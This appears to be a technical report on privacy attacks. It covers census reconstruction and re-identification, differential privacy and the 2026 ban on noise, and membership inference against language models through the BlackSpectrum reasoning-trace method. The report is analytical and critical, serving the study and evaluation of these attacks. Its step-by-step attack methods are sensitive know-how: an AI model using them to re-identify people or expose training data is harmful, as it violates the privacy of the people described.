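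Some blocks can be reconstructed without a computer. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident, and three tables show that he was a White, non-Hispanic man aged 25 to 29. A block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents, and the team used software to prove that only one set of 16 records fits the block's tables. The set includes one man aged 67 to 69, who is White and non-Hispanic. Someone who knows that a man of that age lives in the block can learn his race and ethnicity from the records.

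Overlapping age groups in the census tables helped with reconstruction. One table split each block's residents into 23 age groups, and another gave single years of age for people under 20. Together, the tables fixed the number of males and females in each of 38 age bands in every block in the country. Only each record's race and ethnicity, and the exact age within the wider bands, remained uncertain.

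The team then calculated how much two solutions for the same block could differ. In 70% of populated blocks, only one list of residents by sex, age band, race and ethnicity fits the tables. These blocks tend to be small, so they contain only 31% of the population, or 97 million people. Across the country, no other solution could differ from the team's in more than 20.1% of records. An outsider can repeat these calculations because they use only public tables. An earlier version of the experiment left out two of the 34 tables. Adding them raised the number of people in blocks with a single solution by 14.3 million.

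This certainty applies to the records after swapping. A perfectly reconstructed record may describe someone whose household the Bureau moved from another block, so the team also had to check the results against people's real answers.

### Linking the records to names

The team simulated an attacker who has a list of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates but doesn't know anyone's race or ethnicity. The attacker finds a reconstructed record with the same block, sex and age and copies its race and ethnicity onto the list. The team then compared the result with the original, unswapped census responses.

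They tried this with two lists. The first combined commercial data that the Bureau had bought around 2010 and was poor, since only 37% of its entries agreed with the census on a person's block, sex and age band. The attacker linked 166 million of its 287 million entries to reconstructed records and got race and ethnicity right for 68 million, or 24% of the list. The second list took its details from the census itself, to represent an attacker with excellent data. With that list, the attacker linked 268 million of 276 million people and got race and ethnicity right for 209 million, or 76%.

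### Better than guessing?

Critics, including the demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, objected that someone could do about as well by guessing. Abowd and colleagues tested this by replacing the reconstructed race and ethnicity with guesses. The percentages are shares of the people the attacker linked:

| Source of race and ethnicity | Correct with commercial data | Correct with census-quality data |
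|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 68.5 million (41.2%) | 208.5 million (77.9%) |
| Most common answer in the block | 76.3 million (45.9%) | 205.1 million (76.6%) |
| Random guess in the block's proportions | 66.3 million (39.9%) | 177.7 million (66.3%) |
| The Bureau's actual swapped records | 80.5 million (48.5%) | 228.4 million (85.3%) |

The critics are right about the national totals. With commercial data, guessing the most common answer in the block is more accurate than the reconstruction. Neighbours often share a race and ethnicity, so a high number of correct answers doesn't show that the tables exposed anyone. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents were White in 2020, so a guess that a particular resident is White will usually be right, and would be just as accurate if she had never filled in the census form.

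The important measure is how much an attacker learns about a person because that person's own record is in the data. Suppose a block has nine White residents and one Asian resident. Guessing "White" for everyone is right 90% of the time but always wrong about the Asian resident, whom the reconstruction can identify. The team therefore looked at people whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common combination in their block and who were the only residents there of their sex and age band. In blocks with a single solution, the attack could infer race and ethnicity for 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy.

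Guessing the most common answer scores zero for this group by definition, so the gap between the two methods overstates the attack's advantage. The 95% is still damaging, because an attacker can pick out unusual residents in the reconstructed records and be fairly confident about them.

Ruggles and Van Riper also argued that randomly generated residents would often match real ones by chance. Abowd and colleagues reply that the test behind this argument let many generated residents match the same real person. If a block has three women aged 30 to 34 and the random process generates ten, the test counts ten matches, while one-to-one matching allows only three.

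*A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022) raised another objection, disputing an earlier estimate of 179 million re-identified people. Muralidhar argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, that each gives people different identities, and that the Bureau had tested only one. The later calculation of how much reconstructions can differ answers this objection for the 97 million people in blocks where only one reconstruction is possible. The objection still has some force for the other 211 million people, and for exact ages above 21.

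The experiment also recovered only race and ethnicity, which neighbours often know already. Abowd and colleagues say similar attacks could reveal whether a couple is same-sex, a child is adopted or a household has more people than its lease allows. That is plausible because the Bureau also published household tables, but the team didn't try to reconstruct households.

### A limit on every attack

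Differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much including someone's record can change the probability of any given release. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer explain that statistical agencies traditionally protect the data first and then measure the remaining risk. Differential privacy sets its limit in advance and makes no assumptions about what an intruder already knows.

Nissim, Cynthia Dwork and two colleagues published the definition in 2006. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases x and x′ that differ by one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

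Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

Here Pr means probability, e is about 2.718, and ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 0, the output can't depend on anyone's record, so it is useless. At ε = 0.5, adding or removing one person can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^0.5, or about 1.65.

This limits membership tests. Suppose Alice has a test for whether Neil was a patient at the addiction clinic, and let S be the set of outputs that would make her say yes. If the test has a 5% false-positive rate, its true-positive rate can be at most 1.65 × 5%, or about 8%. The limit applies to any test, even if Alice knows every other patient. If she first thought there was a 50% chance that Neil was a patient, a positive result could raise that to at most 62%.

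### Adding noise to a count

The usual way to protect a count is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random number z drawn from a distribution with density

(ε/2) × e^(−ε|z|)

Small errors are the most likely, and the density falls by a factor of e^ε for each extra unit of error. Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most 1, so the noise needed to produce the same published number also changes by at most 1. The density of that noise therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε, which is the limit set by the definition.

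The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 2.8 at ε = 0.5. Suppose Alice tries a differencing attack on the clinic. She asks for the number of patients in Neil's town, and then for the number who don't share his age, job and postcode. If he is a patient, the true counts might be 58 and 57. Each answer has its own noise, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × 2.8, or about 4, which makes a true difference of 1 hard to detect.

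### How budgets add up

As with fresh noise in any query system, Alice could repeat her questions and average the answers. Differential privacy doesn't make this impossible, but it measures the cost. If one release has a budget of ε₁ and another, with independent noise, has a budget of ε₂, one person's record can change the probability of any pair of outputs by a factor of at most

e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂)

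The privacy budgets therefore add up. After 100 answers at ε = 0.5, the total is 50, and the guarantee is meaningless because e^50 is about 5 × 10^21. To keep the guarantee, the operator has to limit the total and stop answering when users reach that limit.

Suppose the total budget is 1. A single answer that uses all of it has noise with a standard deviation of 1.4. If Alice splits the budget evenly over 100 repeats of the query, each answer gets 0.01 and its noise has a standard deviation of 141. Averaging the 100 answers reduces that to 14, which is still ten times the noise she would get by asking once.

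Publishing a separate count for every block in a county uses no more of the privacy budget than publishing one count, because each person lives in only one block. But a table by age and another by occupation both include everyone, so their budgets add up. Budgets also add up when different organisations publish data about the same people, provided they all use differential privacy. An exact statistic has no finite ε, so publishing one alongside the noisy releases removes the overall guarantee.

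Once the noisy figures are public, no further calculation can weaken the guarantee. Suppose an attacker runs the output through a program, f, and gets a result in some set S. The output must have belonged to the set of outputs that f turns into members of S, and the definition already limits the probability of every set of outputs. This covers subtraction, averaging, integer programming and comparison with outside data. The agency can also adjust its figures, for instance by changing a count of −2 to 0, as long as it doesn't use the confidential records again.

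### What the Bureau did in 2020

For the 2020 census, the Bureau added noise to counts at every level from the nation down to the block. It then adjusted the counts so that they were all whole numbers, none were negative, and those for smaller areas added up to those for larger ones. It created a set of artificial records that matched the adjusted counts and produced the tables from these records. It published each state's total population without noise, because these totals determine how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives.

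The Bureau chose a large budget, with ε set at 17.14 for the data on people used to redraw electoral districts. Because e^17.14 is about 28 million, the formal guarantee is very weak. In practice the Bureau spread the budget over many statistics and geographic levels, so any one block count used only a small part of it. Abowd and colleagues found that the 2020 system defended against attacks based on reconstruction. They also concluded that suppression and stronger swapping would either fail to protect people or damage the redistricting data too much. This evidence concerns particular attacks, though, and comes largely from the agency that chose the system.

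According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the noise led to concerns that the statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. The relative error is largest for small places. With the noise from the earlier example, a block of 30 people has a typical error of 2.8, or about 9%. Across 100 such blocks, the errors partly cancel, so the total of 3,000 people has a typical error of 28, or about 1%.

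Removing negative counts causes a different kind of error that doesn't cancel out. At ε = 0.5, changing every negative count to 0 raises a true count of 0 to 1 on average. Over 1,000 empty categories, this adds about 1,000 people who don't exist. If the total has to stay the same, the adjustment must take about 1,000 people from larger groups. The 2020 tables also contained oddities such as blocks with children but no adults.

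### The 2026 ban on noise

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June, forbids "noise infusion" in anything published by the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies must prefer coarsening, which means rounding figures, merging categories or publishing ranges, and may use suppression only as a last resort. The Census Bureau interprets the ban to also cover synthetic data and swapping, the main protection used in 2010. Data already published, including the 2020 census, will not change.

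Coarsened totals can still be combined. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a blog post that other computer scientists co-signed, imagines a county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To hide the individual firms, the Bureau publishes only the number of employees in each town's two firms, in the two breweries and in the two bottlers. Suppose the figures are:

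- firms in North Bend: 25
- firms in South Bend: 20
- breweries: 32
- bottlers: 13

The North Bend brewery could then have anywhere from 12 to 25 employees. But suppose the Bureau also reports that the county's two publicly owned firms, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler, have 28 employees between them. Adding the breweries' total to the publicly owned firms' total counts the North Bend brewery twice and both South Bend firms once. Subtracting the South Bend total and halving the result gives the North Bend brewery's workforce, (32 + 28 − 20)/2 = 20. Three totals that each cover two firms therefore reveal one firm's exact workforce. Rounding the totals would leave a range of possible answers, but further tables could narrow it.

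Supporters of the order also have a reasonable argument. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) describes a public session in August at which the Bureau's leaders explained the policy. One argument was that users can see when an agency has merged or withheld figures and allow for it, whereas noise is less visible. Hart also argued that setting ε is a policy choice about how much risk to accept, even though it looks technical. Differential privacy can be used to calculate what a given ε guarantees, but not to determine which value the public should accept.

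The order is likely to harm mainly small places and groups. North Carolina's budget office notes that noise had let the Bureau publish more data about them (NC OSBM, 2026). The Association of Public Data Users expects less privacy, less usable data or both. It also blames the order for an indefinite delay to the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large annual survey (APDU, *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)*, 2026). The Bureau says it is working to minimise delays and expects the survey to comply fully by 2029.

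The courts have not settled whether the 2020 method was lawful. Alabama sued in 2021, before the Bureau released the redistricting data, but a federal court refused to stop the release. In September 2025, Republican groups in Florida sued over both differential privacy and imputation, the practice of filling in records for people the census failed to reach. According to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*, a court dismissed the suit in February 2026 because it came too late, and dismissed a revised version in July because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. Perry (2026), in *Federal court nixes challenge by Byron Donalds, GOP college groups*, reports that the revised version focused on imputation. The plaintiffs have appealed to the Supreme Court. The questions in the Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* concern imputation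 and the timing of the suit, so a ruling on differential privacy looks unlikely.

The order doesn't change the law that makes census responses confidential. At the August session, the Bureau's leaders said reconstruction and re-identification of individual responses remain unacceptable. They have also ruled out probabilistic rounding, which rounds each number up or down at random, for the 2030 census, but the Bureau may approve it for other products. Dwork says the Bureau had planned to use differential privacy again in 2030. To prevent reconstruction, it now has to publish coarser tables and leave gaps in the data.

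Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census* reports that the administration has proposed excluding noncitizens without green cards and dropping the questions on race and ethnicity. Without those questions, the 2030 tables couldn't reveal the race and ethnicity answers that the 2010 experiment recovered, but tables on age, sex and households would still describe individual people.

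The Census Bureau plans to publish a trial set of protected tables in mid-2027, and Hart reports that public feedback will inform its decisions in 2028. As of August 2026, the Bureau had not explained how, without a privacy budget, it would measure the risk from coarsened and suppressed tables.

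## BlackSpectrum: a membership test on commercial models' reasoning traces

Companies that sell access to language models don't publish tables of their training data, so an outsider has no totals to subtract or averages to compare. They can only give the model text and read its output. BlackSpectrum, an attack from January 2026, uses the reasoning trace to look for signs that a passage was in the training data. Its developers expected a model to be confident about passages it was trained on and more hesitant about others.

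BlackSpectrum separated member passages from non-member passages on all four models its developers tried. However, the members were all older than the non-members, so the traces may show only that some passages look new.

### From a trace to a score

The attacker gives the model a short passage and asks it to consider whether it has seen the passage before, try to identify the source, and then give the next word. The attacker ignores the next word and keeps the reasoning trace.

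One example used a passage from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In its trace, Claude described the passage as very familiar, picked out a nursery rhyme and named the novel, but added that it couldn't recall the exact text. BlackSpectrum scores traces like this with an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

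Let s be the list for the passage and r the list for the trace. A trace about a passage on whales will mention whales whether or not the model trained on it. BlackSpectrum therefore removes the part of r that points in the same direction as s:

r′ = r − [(r · s) / (s · s)] s

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results.

BlackSpectrum then needs examples of traces from very familiar and very unfamiliar text. For the familiar end, the developers used 50 well-known proverbs, which most models can complete word for word. For the other end, they wanted invented fragments that could continue in many ways. These are harder to produce because ordinary sentences are predictable. After "He poured the coffee into the", for instance, the next word is probably "cup". The developers had GPT-3.5 write 100 openings that sounded like proverbs, and used GPT-2, a small older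 model, to measure how open each one was:

H = −Σ P(w) log₂ P(w)

Here P(w) is the probability GPT-2 assigns to w as the next word, and the sum covers every word in its vocabulary. H is 0 if one word is certain and 3 if eight words are equally likely. The developers kept the 50 openings with the highest H.

The attacker collects three traces for each proverb and each fragment, removes the overlap with the passage as before, and averages each group. Call the average for the proverbs a and the average for the fragments b. The score measures where a new trace falls between them:

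score = 1 − [(r′ − a) · (b − a)] / [(b − a) · (b − a)]

A trace at the proverb average scores 1, and one at the fragment average scores 0. Suppose the lists had only three numbers, with s = (1, 0, 0) and r = (0.5, 0.6, 0.3). Removing the overlap leaves r′ = (0, 0.6, 0.3). If a = (0, 0.8, 0.2) and b = (0, 0.2, 0.8), the fraction is 0.18/0.72 = 0.25. The score is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so this trace is closer to the proverb average.

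### Results on four models

The developers tested BlackSpectrum on 1,605 passages from 55 arXiv papers and 6,112 passages from 184 books, using passages of 32, 64 and 128 tokens. The members are 25 papers and 105 bestselling books that earlier researchers had labelled as training data. The non-members are 30 papers and 79 books that came out after May 2025, too late for the models to have trained on them.

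This table shows the AUC for single passages and for whole papers or books, which the developers scored by combining the scores of their passages:

| Model | arXiv passages | Whole papers | Book passages | Whole books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 0.736 | 0.965 | 0.735 | 0.902 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.721 | 0.977 | 0.754 | 0.941 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.733 | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.983 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.585 | 0.731 | 0.707 | 0.912 |

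The developers averaged their results over three traces per passage but report that one trace is enough to get the main results.

Even at face value, these scores are weak evidence about a single passage. At a 5% false-positive rate, BlackSpectrum flagged an average of 18% of the member passages from arXiv and 25% of those from books. If a tenth of the candidate passages were members, only about 36% of the book passages it flagged would be members. For whole books, the true-positive rate rises to 68%, and about 60% of the flagged books would be members, far short of the 95% precision that Jebreel and colleagues ask for.

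Combining the passages from each arXiv paper, about 30 per paper, raised Claude's AUC from 0.733 to 0.901. If the passages' errors were independent, it would have risen to more than 0.99, so errors on passages from the same paper tend to occur together. This could happen if the score depends partly on a paper's subject or style. The true-positive rates for whole papers are also very uncertain, because with only 30 non-member papers, a 5% false-positive rate amounts to one or two papers.

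The developers compared BlackSpectrum with three older tests that use only the model's answers, and with five simple tests of their own that use the trace. The table gives the average AUC for single passages:

| Test | What it measures | arXiv | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackSpectrum | Position between the two averages | 0.694 | 0.748 |
| DE-COP | Whether the model picks the true passage in a quiz | 0.577 | not tested |
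| SaMIA | Overlap between the model's continuations and the real one | 0.497 | 0.536 |
| CDD | Similarity of repeated continuations | 0.471 | 0.515 |
| Hesitant words | How often the trace contains words such as "maybe" | 0.481 | 0.558 |
| Compression | How predictable GPT-2 finds the trace | 0.480 | 0.586 |
| Consistency by character | Similarity of repeated traces | 0.511 | 0.531 |
| Consistency by token | Similarity of repeated traces | 0.537 | 0.545 |
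| Certainty rating | How certain GPT-3.5 judges the trace to be | 0.499 | 0.601 |

DE-COP's figure covers only two models, because it needs 24 queries per passage and many newer models refused its questions on copyright grounds. The developers concluded that even their simple trace tests beat the older ones. That is broadly true for books, but on arXiv passages all five were close to guessing, and DE-COP did better on the two models it covered. The older tests were also at a disadvantage because they work best on models that only continue a text, which the developers had to imitate by telling chat models to answer directly without thinking.

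A fairer comparison applies BlackSpectrum's own method to Claude's final answers. In the published figures for this experiment, the accuracy and AUC columns are almost certainly swapped. For arXiv passages, they give the original trace-based test an accuracy of 0.733 and an AUC of 0.671, while the main results reverse these two values and give the same true-positive rate. With the columns corrected, the AUC is 0.51 for answers alone, 0.73 for traces alone, and 0.73 for the two together.

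The book figures don't match the main results, even with the columns swapped, so they probably come from a different run or sample. Whichever column is the AUC, answers score below 0.6 and traces above 0.67, so the mistake doesn't change the conclusion that these traces reveal more than these answers. But the prompt limits the final answer to the next word, which leaves little to analyse. An attacker could instead ask the model to describe in its answer how familiar the passage seems, and the experiment doesn't show how much that would reveal.

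The developers also tested the method with parts left out. With Gemini on arXiv passages, skipping the step that removes the passage's content lowered the AUC from 0.721 to 0.608. Using the invented fragments without selecting the most open ones lowered it only to 0.711. Five proverbs and five fragments worked nearly as well as 50 of each, and poems or song lyrics could replace the proverbs. Longer passages generally gave better results.

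### Old texts against new texts

A membership experiment should compare texts that differ only in whether the model trained on them. BlackSpectrum's members and non-members also differ in age. A new paper may mention a recent model, and a new novel may mention a recent event. If a reasoning trace includes a remark that a passage seems to postdate the model's training data, BlackSpectrum can score the passage as a non-member without detecting any effect of training.

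Researchers check for this kind of distribution shift with a blind baseline, a method that guesses membership from the passages without consulting the model. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built such baselines for eight collections that researchers had used to test attacks. One was BookMIA, which contains passages from books that GPT-3 had memorised and from books first published in or after 2023. They trained a simple program on the word counts of 80% of the passages, then had it sort the rest. It reached an AUC of 0.914, compared with 0.88 for the best reported attack on GPT-3.

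Some of that success came from character names, which recur across passages from the same book. When Das and colleagues kept each author's books entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, the AUC fell to 0.803, still slightly above BlackSpectrum's best result for book passages. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because BookMIA passages are 512 tokens long and BlackSpectrum's are at most 128, and a word counter has less evidence in a shorter passage.

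Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) found in *SoK* that word counts could separate older from newer Wikipedia passages only 32 tokens long, with an AUC of 0.988. The passages described events, so they often contained the year. Less obvious clues appeared in BookMIA, where the most useful words included the contraction fragments "didn" and "wasn" because formatting differed between the older and newer books.

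Meeus and colleagues also examined a collection of books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The researchers who assembled the collection had matched members and non-members by original publication date, all between 1850 and 1910. Word counts still separated the two groups almost perfectly because the library had changed the standard text at the start and end of its files. Removing the first and last tenth of every book reduced the AUC only to 0.889.

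Scientific papers are harder to sort by word counts. Meeus and colleagues got an AUC of 0.690 on a collection of full arXiv papers, where years were the best clue, and 0.596 on a collection of arXiv abstracts. Abstracts rarely mention years, and the best clues there were words for topics that had become more common, such as "training" and "github". BlackSpectrum's scores for arXiv passages are similar, ranging from 0.585 to 0.736.

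Shortening the time gap between the two groups doesn't always solve the problem. In one collection of arXiv papers from February and March 2023, Das and colleagues found that the March papers were about 25 times as likely as the February papers to contain either "GPT-4" or a label from a conference template. GPT-4's release and the conference's deadline were both in March. A blind baseline based on telltale words identified 2.7% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly more than the best attack.

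BlackSpectrum takes its members from earlier collections of this kind and adds even newer non-members. One of its sources is DE-COP, which extended BookMIA and built a similar collection from arXiv. Das and colleagues expected the extended book collection to have the same flaw as the original. BlackSpectrum uses eight other tests for comparison, but none is blind, so their results don't show how well someone could guess membership from the passages alone.

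Some of the results suggest that the two groups differ in other ways. On whole arXiv papers with Gemini, SaMIA had an AUC of 0.039. This test gives a higher score when the model's continuation is closer to the real one, so Gemini came closer to the real text of the new paper in about 96% of pairs of old and new papers, the opposite of the pattern SaMIA was designed to detect. With 25 old papers and 30 new ones, chance would rarely push the AUC below about 0.35. The new papers may have been easier to continue, or Gemini may have avoided repeating text it knew.

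The certainty ratings are harder to explain. On whole books, they gave an AUC of 0.790 for Claude and 0.836 for GPT-5 mini, as the developers expected. On whole arXiv papers, they gave 0.077 and 0.032. If the developers scored both collections in the same direction, the traces for new papers almost always sounded more certain than those for old ones. BlackSpectrum itself still scored 0.901 for Claude on the arXiv papers, so it can't simply be detecting confident language there.

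The member and non-member books also differ in fame. The members are bestsellers that people have quoted, reviewed and summarised for years, while the non-members, published after May 2025, could not have had much coverage in these models' training data. Claude could have learned to recognise *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from study guides. To show that BlackSpectrum detects training on a book's text, its developers would need old, well-known books that are discussed in the model's training data but not included in it.

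### Removing the passage doesn't remove its age

Subtracting the passage's content answers only the simplest of these objections, that a trace merely repeats words from the passage and BlackSpectrum then sorts passages by topic. The test got worse when the developers skipped this step, so direct repetition was obscuring the signal more than creating it.

But the step removes only one direction from a list of several hundred numbers. Suppose a passage describes an experiment on GPT-5, and the model reasons in its trace that the paper must be too recent to recognise. The passage doesn't discuss its own age or the limits of the model's knowledge. Those ideas change the trace's list in directions that differ from the passage's, so most of their effect remains after the subtraction. In the three-number example, the step sets the first number to 0 but doesn't change the other two, which could be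 affected by any of the model's guesses about the passage's date.

The prompt makes this more likely by asking the model to identify the passage's source. A model that has never seen the passage can still infer from the subject matter that it comes from "a recent paper". Its trace would contain more guesswork than a trace about a proverb, so BlackSpectrum would give it a low score.

Comparing the four models doesn't settle the matter either. GPT-5 mini scored much lower than the others on arXiv passages, so BlackSpectrum's score depends on the model as well as the passages. But that gap could come from differences in how well the models can date a text or how much of their reasoning they show.

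### Keeping the attack and changing the non-members

In *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026) measured how much changing the non-members can inflate a result. They fine-tuned a small language model on half of the titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration, then tested an attack based on how well the model predicted each title. The AUC was about 0.6 when the non-members were the other half of the Biden titles, but rose above 0.95 when they were titles from the second Trump administration. The model, the attack and the members were the same both times, so the rise came entirely from the difference between the two administrations' titles.

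The Biden comparison is trustworthy because the training and test titles came from the same source. An outsider testing a commercial model has no such comparison, so Even and colleagues developed a correction. They train a classifier to estimate the probability, π, that a text is a member from its content alone, much like a blind baseline. They then give each non-member a weight of

π / (1 − π)

A non-member that looks 80% likely to be a member gets a weight of 4, and one that looks 20% likely gets 0.25. The comparison therefore relies mainly on non-members that resemble the members. With this correction, the AUC for the Trump titles fell back to about 0.6.

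Even and colleagues also applied the correction to Pythia-12b, a model with public training data. On text from arXiv, GitHub and PubMed Central, where members and non-members were easy to tell apart, the apparent signal largely disappeared. This doesn't prove that BlackSpectrum's signal would disappear, because they tested attacks that use the model's predictions, not its traces. But researchers could apply the same correction to BlackSpectrum's scores without access to the model's training data.

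The correction needs some non-members that could plausibly have been members. If a classifier can separate old books from new ones almost perfectly, few suitable non-members remain. A non-member with π = 0.999 would get a weight of 999 and could outweigh hundreds of others. For books on either side of a cutoff date, it may be better to find different non-members than to reweight the existing ones.

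### How well membership tests work on matched texts

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) is a collection designed to avoid distribution shift. It uses OLMo 2, a family of language models whose developers released all the training data, so it is known which texts are members. Shi and colleagues chose non-members from the same sources as the members and rejected any that shared too many 13-token sequences with the training data. They then searched for sets of members that matched the non-members in length and vocabulary, and in date and quality where they had that information. A blind baseline based on word counts scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on all nine types of text, so it couldn't tell members from non-members.

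On these matched texts, the highest average AUC among the 18 tests was 0.68, which two tests reached. One of the two, among the oldest and simplest tests, compares how well the model predicts a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. The 15 tests that need no labelled examples averaged 0.58.

Sets of maths problems written for training or testing were a large exception to those averages, as they were much easier to detect than anything else. For the more effective tests, the average AUC was 0.88 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 0.90 on a version with worked solutions. On the largest OLMo 2 model, the five best tests averaged 0.97 on GSM8K. Other mathematical text, such as questions from an online forum, scored only about 0.6. Repetition in the training data doesn't explain the difference, because web pages were the most repeated type of text and were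 harder to detect. A researcher therefore has a much better chance of proving that benchmark questions leaked into training than a novelist has of proving that a page of prose did.

Shi and colleagues also measured the effect of unmatched groups by keeping the non-members and replacing the members with randomly chosen ones. The AUC of one test changed by 0.42, and every test's AUC changed significantly on at least three of the seven types of text they compared. On mathematical web pages, the AUC of one simple test rose by 0.29 and that of another fell by 0.31, so unmatched groups can also make a test look worse than it is.

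The tests that use the model's word probabilities were the most sensitive. Results from those that use only its written output changed by at most 0.12, but this is weak evidence that BlackSpectrum is less vulnerable too. The output tests were close to guessing on the matched texts, so they had little signal to distort. Unlike BlackSpectrum, they also don't involve asking the model where a passage came from. And using random members from the same source is a milder change than strictly dividing old books from new ones.

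None of the 18 tests uses reasoning traces, and no one appears to have independently replicated BlackSpectrum as of early December 2026. The obvious experiment is to run BlackSpectrum on a reasoning model with public training data, using matched texts like these. If it still scored above 0.7 on ordinary prose, traces would be a more serious leak than the word probabilities that most commercial services already withhold.

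There is reason to doubt that it would score so well. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested an attack that uses far more information than an outsider has. They trained 128 extra copies of each model on random halves of a collection of web pages. For any page, they could compare the target model's predictions with those of copies that had trained on it and copies that hadn't. Because the training pages were chosen at random, there was no distribution shift. The AUC stayed below 0.7 when they matched the amount of training data to each model's size and made one pass through it, as is common for large models. It reached 0.753 for one model trained for one pass on about a seventh of the usual amount of data.

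The result also depends heavily on repetition. One small model had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through its data, but 0.744 when Hayes and colleagues trained it for two passes on half as much data. Another model's AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Bestsellers and their most famous lines appear in many places online, so a commercial model may process them many times, and some of BlackSpectrum's success on books could be real. It would probably do worse on a private letter that appears in the training data once. The models Hayes and colleagues trained were also much smaller than commercial ones, with at most about a billion weights, so 0.7 isn't a firm limit for larger models.

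The attack can detect pages that would be very hard to recover from the model. Of the 1,000 pages it rated most likely to be members, 713 were. Hayes and colleagues then measured how likely the model was to reproduce each of these pages from its opening words. Even for the easiest page, an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of success.

Tests that use only a model's ordinary output have also improved. Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, report that earlier tests of this kind often failed on a different type of text, and propose a stronger one called SimMIA. The newer *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) tries to estimate the word probabilities that commercial services hide. On open models, its test matched or beat many that use the real probabilities. Hiding the probabilities therefore loses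 some of its protective value, but even the best tests with full access to them averaged only 0.68 on the matched texts in *OLMo-Detect*.

### A genetic test with a different reference

BlackSpectrum has little in common with a tracker. The attacker needs one query per passage and never subtracts one group's answer from another's, so overlap and additivity don't matter. The attack doesn't need exact answers either, since a model can write a different trace each time. Of the tracker's four conditions, only outside knowledge applies, because the attacker must already have the passage. A provider therefore couldn't stop BlackSpectrum by refusing queries that overlap with earlier ones.

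The closer precedent is the genetic test by Homer and colleagues, which compared a person's DNA with the averages for a study and a reference group. BlackSpectrum tests whether a trace is closer to the average for proverbs or for invented fragments. An attacker can combine weak evidence from thousands of SNPs in the genetic test, or from dozens of passages in one book with BlackSpectrum.

A test that combines many measurements also adds up any bias they share. In the experiment by Braun and colleagues, a mismatch too small to notice at one SNP made almost every outsider look like a participant once the test added up half a million SNPs. BlackSpectrum's AUCs for whole books could be high for the same reason. If every passage in a new book looks slightly new, averaging the passages makes the book's age easier to detect, whether or not the model trained on it.

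In the genetic test, a well-matched reference group shows what a typical outsider looks like. BlackSpectrum has no such group. Its proverbs and invented fragments show how a model handles extremely familiar and extremely uninformative text, but not how it handles an ordinary page of a novel it never trained on. Testing whether a model trained on a 1990s thriller requires traces for pages of other 1990s thrillers known to be absent from its training data. For a commercial model, probably only the provider knows which thrillers those are.

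## Combining many answers: repeated samples and successive model versions

BlackSpectrum needs only one trace per passage. Other attacks on language models combine several outputs, as a tracker does. Some collect many answers to one question and measure how much they vary. Others ask two versions of a model the same question and compare the answers, which is closer to subtracting one salary total from another.

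### Why practised problems get similar answers

Developers often improve a model's reasoning with a form of reinforcement learning that uses problems with checkable answers, such as maths exercises. The model writes several attempts at each problem, a program marks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, give the weight that one common algorithm assigns to each attempt:

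weight = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. When the problem comes up again, the model is more likely to write something like one of its four successes, and training reinforces that too. Over many rounds, a few routes to the answer displace the rest.

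Tests that measure how well a model predicts a given text tend not to detect which problems were used in reinforcement learning, because the model never trains on a fixed solution. In *From Representation to Readout* (2026), researchers trained copies of Qwen2-7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a set that included 64 maths problems, and held back 64 others from the same collection. A test based on how well the model predicted worked solutions had an AUC of 0.91 after two passes of ordinary fine-tuning on such solutions. After a matching amount of reinforcement learning, the test's AUC was 0.49, the same as before any training. The model had become worse at predicting the worked solutions, but by the same amount for the trained and held-back problems.

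Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, studied the model's own attempts instead. They trained another Qwen model for about six passes through a set of maths problems and sampled 32 attempts at each of 300 problems at several stages of training. The attempts became steadily more alike in wording, logic and meaning.

They also counted the three-word sequences that recurred across attempts at the same problem. Between steps 50 and 200 of training, the number of recurring sequences that expressed mathematical steps rose from 856 to 4,673 for practised problems and from 840 to 3,476 for unpractised ones. Training therefore made the model's reasoning more uniform on both kinds of problem, and a membership test has to detect the extra uniformity on the practised ones.

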